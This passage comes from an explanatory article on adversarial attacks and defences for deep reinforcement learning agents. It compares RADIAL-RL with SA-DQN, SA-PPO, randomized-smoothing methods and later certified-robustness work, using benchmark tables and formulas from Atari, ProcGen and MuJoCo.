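RADIAL-A3C did worse on BankHeist. It scored 975 at 1/255, below the 1,102.5 of an A3C agent with no robust training, and outscored that agent only at 3/255 and above. SA-DQN beat it at every attack size. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers probably chose these games because they suit Q-learning. A3C failed to learn Freeway, so they left that game out of the A3C results. On RoadRunner, however, RADIAL-A3C lost so little reward that it overtook RADIAL-DQN at 5/255.

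RADIAL-DQN also took about half as long to train as SA-DQN on the same hardware (17 hours, including its ordinary training phase, versus 35), even though it trained for more steps. Oikarinen and colleagues describe it as about six times faster to train, but that figure evidently leaves out the ordinary phase. Most of the time saved probably comes from using IBP instead of CROWN-IBP. Simply switching SA-DQN to IBP doesn't always work. In one test, an SA-DQN agent trained with IBP still won at Pong but scored 0 on BankHeist, even without an attack.

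### ProcGen: levels the agent has never seen

An Atari agent plays nearly the same game every time, so it might be robust only on familiar screens. Oikarinen and colleagues tested this on ProcGen, a set of games with levels generated by a program. They trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each game for 25 million steps, using a much larger network than in the Atari tests. They then ran 1,000 episodes on the training levels and 1,000 on levels drawn from the game's full range. They said nobody had previously tested the robustness of ProcGen agents.

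The results differ sharply between Fruitbot, in which a robot collects fruit and avoids other food, and the platform game Jumper.

| Game and levels | Agent | Nominal | PGD 1/255 | PGD 3/255 | PGD 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruitbot, training | PPO | 30.20 | 25.72 | 15.56 | 8.79 |
| Fruitbot, training | RADIAL-PPO | 28.03 | 27.93 | 27.84 | 27.50 |
| Fruitbot, full range | PPO | 26.09 | 22.53 | 13.51 | 8.51 |
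| Fruitbot, full range | RADIAL-PPO | 26.08 | 26.06 | 25.87 | 25.81 |
| Jumper, training | PPO | 8.69 | 6.61 | 4.50 | 3.42 |
| Jumper, training | RADIAL-PPO | 6.59 | 6.70 | 6.55 | 6.83 |
| Jumper, full range | PPO | 4.22 | 3.90 | 3.10 | 3.15 |
| Jumper, full range | RADIAL-PPO | 3.85 | 3.93 | 3.75 | 3.59 |

On Fruitbot's full range of levels, RADIAL-PPO matched ordinary PPO without an attack and lost only 1% of its reward under an attack of size 5/255, where ordinary PPO lost two thirds. In these tests, the agents always took their most probable action. When they instead drew actions at random according to their probabilities, ordinary PPO scored higher without an attack, 24.63 to 22.18. RADIAL-PPO also struggled to generalise when it was trained on only 10 levels.

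RADIAL training reduced nominal reward more on Jumper, where RADIAL-PPO's was 24% lower than PPO's on the training levels. RADIAL-PPO's scores barely changed under attack. On the full range of levels, both agents played poorly, and RADIAL-PPO's advantage under attacks of size 5/255 was only 0.44 points.

The ProcGen results support the claim that RADIAL training scales to larger networks and carries over to new levels. They don't show that RADIAL beats other robust methods, because the only comparison was with ordinary PPO. Oikarinen and colleagues reported no GWC scores for these games, so the evidence of robustness comes entirely from PGD attacks.

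### MuJoCo: higher scores, but a steeper decline

MuJoCo simulates robots, and its agents observe a short list of measurements instead of thousands of pixels, so the values of ε are on a different scale from those in the Atari tests. The MuJoCo tests used the *maximal action difference* (MAD) attack, which Zhang and colleagues designed. It searches for the perturbation that most changes the agent's action and does not require an estimate of future reward. Each score is an average over 50 episodes.

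| Robot | Agent | Nominal | MAD 0.0375 | MAD 0.075 | MAD 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | PPO | 3,635 | 1,969 | 1,283 | 670 |
| Walker2D | SA-PPO | 3,776 | 3,924 | 3,264 | 3,652 |
| Walker2D | RADIAL-PPO | 5,252 | 5,108 | 4,475 | 3,895 |
| HalfCheetah | PPO | 5,566 | 5,518 | 5,179 | 1,484 |
| HalfCheetah | SA-PPO | 4,175 | 4,169 | 4,179 | 4,173 |
| HalfCheetah | RADIAL-PPO | 4,724 | 4,630 | 4,480 | 4,009 |

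On Walker2D, a two-legged walking robot, RADIAL-PPO had the highest average reward at every attack size. It had much of its lead over SA-PPO even without an attack, and the lead shrank as the attack grew. At an attack size of 0.15, RADIAL-PPO had lost 26% of its nominal reward and SA-PPO only 3%. The remaining 243-point gap is about what chance alone could produce over 50 episodes.

RADIAL lost most clearly on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot. Ordinary PPO beat both robust agents at every attack size up to 0.075 and collapsed only at 0.15. At 0.15, the size the robust agents had trained for, SA-PPO beat RADIAL-PPO by a margin that was small relative to the errors. SA-PPO's reward hardly changed at any attack size, so it might be preferable when predictable behaviour matters most, though RADIAL-PPO might be the better choice if most observations are expected to be clean.

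Unequal training could explain part of RADIAL-PPO's lead on Walker2D. Zhang and colleagues trained SA-PPO for roughly 2 million steps on Walker2D and Hopper, while Oikarinen and colleagues used 4.096 million for all three robots. Oikarinen and colleagues ran the SA-PPO code themselves and gave a single number of steps for the agents they compared, which implies that the baselines also trained for 4.096 million, though they don't state this for each baseline. They also raised the training ε on Walker2D from Zhang and colleagues' 0.05 to 0.075, so these SA-PPO scores aren't comparable with those in the 2020 paper.

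### Were the attacks strong enough?

Some agents scored higher under attack than without it. RADIAL-DQN's average on Freeway rose from 33.2 to 33.4 at 3/255, and RADIAL-PPO's on Jumper's training levels rose from 6.59 to 6.83 at 5/255. Oikarinen and colleagues saw such increases as a sign that untargeted PGD is a weak attack, since the action it triggers can be better than the agent's usual choice.

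The increases are small enough that many could be due to luck, but the attack does have a real weakness. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the example of an Atari shooting game in which the best action is to stay and shoot, and staying without shooting can get the agent killed. An attack that looks for any action other than the best one may miss the fatal one, because it ignores what happens next in the game. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, also argue that finding the strongest adversary is difficult, and that doing so efficiently is another problem.

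Before RADIAL-RL appeared, Weng had worked on an attack that looks ahead. In *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control*, Weng, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) first learn a model of how the agent's surroundings respond to its actions, then use the model's predictions to choose perturbations. They tested the attack on four simulated control tasks, including ones with a walking robot and a humanoid. It was much more effective than attacks without such a model at reducing reward and driving agents into unsafe states.

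The RADIAL team ran a small test of RADIAL-PPO against an attack of this kind. A learned model predicted where the robot would be three steps later, and the attack searched for a perturbation of the current observation that would move the robot as far as possible from that position. At ε = 0.075, the results were close to those under MAD:

| Robot | MAD | Model-based attack |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | 4,475 | 4,350 |
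| Hopper | 3,252 | 3,439 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,480 | 4,383 |

The team called these results preliminary. They reported no scores for PPO or SA-PPO under the same attack, so the test doesn't show whether RADIAL training was responsible for them. The attack was also designed only to push the robot off its predicted path, and a robot can leave that path without falling over. The team suggested that an attack designed to make the agent fail, with a better-tuned model, would be a harder test.

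## How did RADIAL agents fare in later tests, and what did the lab build next?

The limit on pixel changes in the 2021 tests excludes much of what can happen to an image, such as the effects of a tilted camera or a brighter screen. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested ordinary DQN, SA-DQN and RADIAL agents against changes in brightness and contrast, rotation, blur, small shifts and compression artefacts. None of these changes requires knowledge of the network.

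Ordinary agents held up better than the robust ones across a wide range of settings when Korkmaz varied the brightness, contrast, rotation and compression. Adding anywhere from 3.1 to 20 to the brightness ruined an adversarially trained agent's play but had a negligible effect on an ordinary agent's. Korkmaz suggests that this is because attacks such as PGD add fine detail, whereas a change in brightness affects whole regions of the image, and training against one leaves an agent more vulnerable to the other. The measurements confirm this difference but don't show that it caused the weakness.

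Oikarinen and colleagues had acknowledged that they addressed only norm-bounded perturbations. They listed contrast and brightness as future work and thought existing techniques could extend RADIAL to cover them. Korkmaz's result is more serious than that limitation because it suggests that robust training made agents more fragile in other ways.

The ordinary agents' advantage disappears when the changes are large enough. All three kinds of agent lost at least 99% of their reward when the BankHeist screen was rotated by 1.4 degrees. The brightness result is hard to reconcile with the 2021 scores. If pixel values ran from 0 to 255, as seems likely from Korkmaz's other settings, adding 4 to every pixel is one of the perturbations allowed at 5/255. In the 2021 tests, RADIAL-DQN kept 88% of its reward on BankHeist and all of it on Pong under PGD attacks of that size. Korkmaz trained new agents,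 which may account for the difference.

### The lab's own retest

Weng's lab retested RADIAL when it published its next method in *Breaking the Barrier* (Sun, Gao and Weng, 2024), a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. The lab attacked Atari agents at ε = 0.01 to 0.05, or about 2.5 to 13 brightness levels, whereas RADIAL-DQN's training covers only one level.

| Game | Agent | No attack | PGD 0.01 | PGD 0.02 | PGD 0.03 | PGD 0.05 |
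|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 20.0 | −20.2 | −21.0 |
| Pong | SA-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | −19.4 | −21.0 | −21.0 |
| Freeway | RADIAL-DQN | 32.6 | 33.0 | 28.4 | 22.8 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 27.2 | 20.4 | 18.8 |

RADIAL-DQN's perfect Pong score at 5/255 in 2021 is consistent with its retest score of 20.0 at 0.02, almost the same perturbation size. That size was close to the agent's limit. In the retest, about two and a half more brightness levels turned a near-perfect win into a near-total loss. Each score is an average over only five episodes, but a 40-point drop in Pong is far too large to be luck. RADIAL-DQN again held up better than SA-DQN, scoring 15,500 on RoadRunner at 0.03 compared with SA-DQN's 780.

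The robot results were less favourable. Sun and colleagues used the MAD attack from the 2021 tests and two kinds of attacker that are reinforcement learning agents, rewarded for lowering the victim's score. One kind chooses the perturbation directly. The other, which comes from *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, chooses a direction in which to push the victim's action, then uses the victim's gradient to find a perturbation that pushes it that way. All attacks used ε = 0.075.

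| Robot | Agent | No attack | MAD | Learned perturbation | Learned direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | PPO | 4,301 | 2,806 | 437 | 275 |
| Walker | RADIAL-PPO | 2,221 | 2,230 | 132 | 152 |
| Hopper | PPO | 3,321 | 2,375 | 695 | 789 |
| Hopper | RADIAL-PPO | 3,291 | 3,056 | 900 | 1,161 |

On Walker, RADIAL-PPO did worse than ordinary PPO without an attack and under both learned attacks. Its score hardly changed under MAD, so it would have looked very stable if MAD had been the only attack tested. On Hopper, RADIAL-PPO beat ordinary PPO under every attack.

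These figures aren't directly comparable with the 5,252 that RADIAL-PPO scored on Walker2D in 2021. Sun and colleagues trained each kind of agent 15 times and reported the median agent's results, because PPO's results vary greatly between training runs. They ran the learned attacks only on that agent. They trained their own new method for 2 million steps but didn't separately state how long they trained RADIAL-PPO, which had 4.096 million steps in 2021. Shorter training could explain some of the drop.

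### Thousands of learned attackers

The strength of a learned attack depends on how well the attacker was trained. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) found that the training settings that produce the strongest attackers against one defence often fail against another. They therefore used 2,328 learned attackers per agent, compared with the 30 to 200 typical of earlier work. They rewrote the code for RADIAL-PPO and competing methods and trained each method for 2 million steps. The table gives the score without an attack, followed by the score against the strongest attacker.

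| Robot | ε | RADIAL-PPO | SA-PPO | Advis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 4,054 → 4,028 | 4,903 → 3,796 | 4,781 → 4,111 |
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,487 → 859 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 2,600 → 1,569 |
| Walker2D | 0.05 | 3,114 → 543 | 6,129 → 401 | 4,627 → 2,155 |

RADIAL-PPO lost less than 1% of its reward on HalfCheetah, where it had done worst relative to SA-PPO in 2021. It lost three quarters of its reward on Hopper and more than four fifths on Walker2D. Two independent teams have now found that learned attackers can drastically reduce RADIAL-PPO's reward on Walker2D, so its high scores there under the MAD attack were a poor measure of its worst-case performance.

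Andam and colleagues also point out that RADIAL's released code uses a different loss from the published one. The code calculates the loss at the lowest, highest and unperturbed probabilities and takes the largest, while the published formula uses the worst case directly. The two rules give the same value whenever the bounds are valid, so the difference is unlikely to explain the scores.

Advis, their own method, builds on RADIAL's worst-case probabilities. To capture damage that RADIAL's step-by-step loss can miss, it multiplies the ratios of worst-case to actual probability over successive steps:

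$$\rho_t=\prod_{k=0}^{t}\frac{\hat\pi(a_k|s_k,\epsilon)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_k|s_k)}$$

The product estimates how much more or less likely a recorded sequence of actions would be under a sustained attack. Weighting the recorded rewards by this product estimates the reward under that attack without playing new games. Advis had the highest worst-case score on all three robots, but its 83-point lead over RADIAL-PPO on HalfCheetah is small compared with the spread of the scores.

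### Acting on noisy copies

Unlike RADIAL, the lab's 2024 method uses *randomized smoothing*. The agent makes many copies of each observation, adds random noise to each, runs its network on all of them and combines the outputs. If the adversary's change to the observation is small compared with the noise, it can shift the combined output only slightly.

Earlier smoothed agents added the noise only after training, and their networks couldn't cope with it. When Sun and colleagues did this to a finished RADIAL-DQN agent, it lost Pong 0 to 21 without any attack. Their solution for DQN, called S-DQN, puts a second network in front of the Q-network to remove the noise. At each step, the agent does the following:

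1. It adds noise with standard deviation σ to each copy of the observation. In Pong and Freeway σ is 0.1, or about 25 brightness levels, and in RoadRunner it is 0.05.
2. The denoiser cleans up each copy.
3. The Q-network chooses an action for each cleaned copy.
4. The agent takes the action with the most votes.

Training changes the denoiser and leaves the Q-network fixed. The loss combines the squared difference between the cleaned observation and the true one with DQN's usual error, calculated from the cleaned observation. The DQN error penalises the denoiser for removing details that matter to play, such as a ball a few pixels wide. Without a denoiser, S-DQN failed to learn Pong or Freeway at all.

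The Q-network can be an ordinary DQN or a robust one such as RADIAL-DQN, so the two defences can work together.

PPO tolerates noise better and needs no denoiser. S-PPO instead uses noisy copies throughout training and takes the median of the network's outputs, since a few extreme values hardly affect a median.

### Attacks that ignore the noise

Ordinary PGD searches for a perturbation that changes the network's response to a single observation. A smoothed agent acts only on noisy copies of that observation, and a perturbation that works on the original may fail on most of them. PGD can therefore do little damage even to an agent that isn't robust. Sun and colleagues' *Smoothed Attack* includes the noise in its search, so it finds perturbations that still work on the noisy copies.

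The difference was large for S-DQN agents built on an ordinary DQN. At ε = 0.05 on Freeway, ordinary PGD lowered the score only from 34.0 to 32.0, while the smoothed version lowered it to 6.6. On RoadRunner, the agent still scored 17,740 under ordinary PGD but 0 under the smoothed version. For S-PPO, including the noise made no significant difference.

Sun and colleagues used the stronger attack on all the smoothed DQN agents in their main comparison. The scores below are averages over Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner, on a scale where 1 is an ordinary DQN's score without an attack.

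| Agent | No attack | PGD 0.01 | PGD 0.02 | PGD 0.03 | PGD 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIAL-DQN | 0.926 | 0.947 | 0.770 | 0.337 | 0.210 |
| RADIAL-DQN, noise added after training | 0.310 | 0.295 | 0.281 | 0.264 | 0.240 |
| S-DQN built on ordinary DQN | 0.989 | 0.818 | 0.660 | 0.601 | 0.377 |
| S-DQN built on RADIAL-DQN | 0.929 | 0.928 | 0.932 | 0.830 | 0.735 |

S-DQN combined with RADIAL was much more robust to large perturbations than either method alone. S-DQN alone did better than RADIAL-DQN only at perturbation sizes of 0.03 or more.

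RADIAL-DQN's 0.210 at ε = 0.05 comes almost entirely from Freeway, where it still scored 21.0. An agent could probably score that much while ignoring the screen. When Sun and colleagues added noise to four already trained networks, all four scored exactly 22.2 on Freeway without an attack, which suggests they were all repeating the same simple behaviour. S-DQN built on RADIAL-DQN scored 32.0 on Freeway under the same ε = 0.05 attack.

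RADIAL was a much poorer starting point for the robots. On Walker, S-PPO combined with RADIAL scored 2,117 without an attack and 689 under the strongest attack. S-PPO combined with a version of SA-PPO scored 4,566 and 4,026, respectively.

### The certified radius

Smoothing also gives a guarantee. Let p₁ be the share of votes for the leading action and p₂ the share for the runner-up. The *certified radius* is

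$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right)$$

No perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below R can change the action. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, a share of 0.5 becomes 0, and 0.90 becomes 1.28.

The formula follows because a perturbation of ℓ2 size d can move each action's vote share, measured as a position on the bell curve, by at most d/σ. In the worst case, the leader falls by d/σ while the runner-up rises by d/σ, so the runner-up can't catch up until 2d/σ equals the original gap between them.

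With σ = 0.1 and vote shares of 0.90 and 0.08, the positions are 1.28 and −1.41, and the radius R is about 0.134. But these shares are estimated from a limited number of noisy copies, so the true shares may be closer together. With 100 copies, Sun and colleagues lower the leader's share by 0.122 and raise the runner-up's by the same amount, so that each limit holds with 95% confidence. This reduces R to about 0.080.

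Because of this correction, even a unanimous vote among 100 copies with σ = 0.1 gives a radius of only about 0.116. S-DQN built on RADIAL-DQN came close to this limit, with 0.104 on Pong and 0.113 on Freeway, so its votes must have been nearly unanimous. More copies would allow larger radii but take more time. In Pong, choosing an action took 0.115 seconds with 100 copies and 0.009 seconds with five. Five copies were enough to play well but too few for a guarantee, because the correction rises to 0.55 and even a unanimous vote gives no positive radius.

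For continuous actions, S-PPO instead limits how far a perturbation can move the action. With σ = 0.2, a perturbation of ℓ2 size 0.1 can't move the median action below the 31st or above the 69th percentile of the unperturbed outputs.

### A lower bound on reward

The same reasoning can cover a whole game. Sun and colleagues treat all the perturbations in a game as one long list of numbers with a total ℓ2 size of at most B. If each of H observations has a budget of ε, then B = ε√H. The median reward under any such attack is at least the reward at this percentile of games played with noise but no attack:

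$$\underline{p}=\Phi\left(-\frac{B}{\sigma}\right)$$

For Pong, H is 2,500 and σ is 0.1. A budget of 0.001 per frame gives B = 0.05 and a percentile of about 31%. A budget of 0.005 gives B = 0.25 and a percentile of about 0.6%, so the guarantee depends on the worst few of the 1,000 games that Sun and colleagues sampled. S-DQN built on RADIAL-DQN had a lower bound of 20 points at the smaller budget and 18 at the larger one. The calculation assumes the agent acts on a single noisy copy at each step, so it doesn't apply to an agent that takes a vote over several copies.

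RoadRunner's lower bounds at the largest budgets are less trustworthy. Because σ is only 0.05 for this game, the bound at a budget of 0.005 depends on the reward that only about one game in 3.5 million would fall below, and 1,000 games are too few to measure it. The reported bound of 14,001 is therefore better read as a rough estimate than as a guarantee.

The guarantees also cover much smaller changes than the attacks in the tests. Changing every pixel of an 84 × 84 frame by one brightness level has an ℓ2 size of 84/255, or 0.33. That is about three times the largest reported radius, 66 times the largest per-frame budget in the reward bounds, and more than the largest budget for an entire game, 0.25. An attack that changes every pixel by the full ε = 0.05 has an ℓ2 size of 4.2. S-DQN scored well in tests against attacks at that ε, but the guarantees don't cover those results.

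RADIAL's output bounds cover a one-level change to every pixel, but not a large change to a few pixels. Smoothing can cover such a change. For example, a smoothing radius of 0.1 allows a single pixel to change by about 25 levels.

### Guarantees that account for bad games

A lower bound on the median reward gives no protection against a disastrous result in the other half of games. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, derived guarantees for a measure that penalises such results:

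$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right]\approx\mathbb{E}[R]+\frac{\beta}{2}\text{Var}[R]$$

R is the total reward and β is negative, so when two agents have the same average reward, the more consistent one scores higher. The approximation holds when β is close to zero.

Sun and colleagues had planned to use guarantees during training next. Li, Panda and Xiang instead raised the guarantees by adjusting how strongly agents avoid risk in training. In a simulated lunar landing, the guaranteed reward rose as they lowered β from −0.3 to −0.7 to make the agent more risk-averse, then fell at −0.8 because the agent became too cautious. Some caution helps in a machine-maintenance task because a risk-averse agent repairs the machine earlier, so a false reading of its wear is less likely to change the decision. The three researchers tested neither RADIAL nor S-DQN, and their agents observed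 a few measurements instead of a screen. Their derivation assumes that the adversary perturbs only the first observation.
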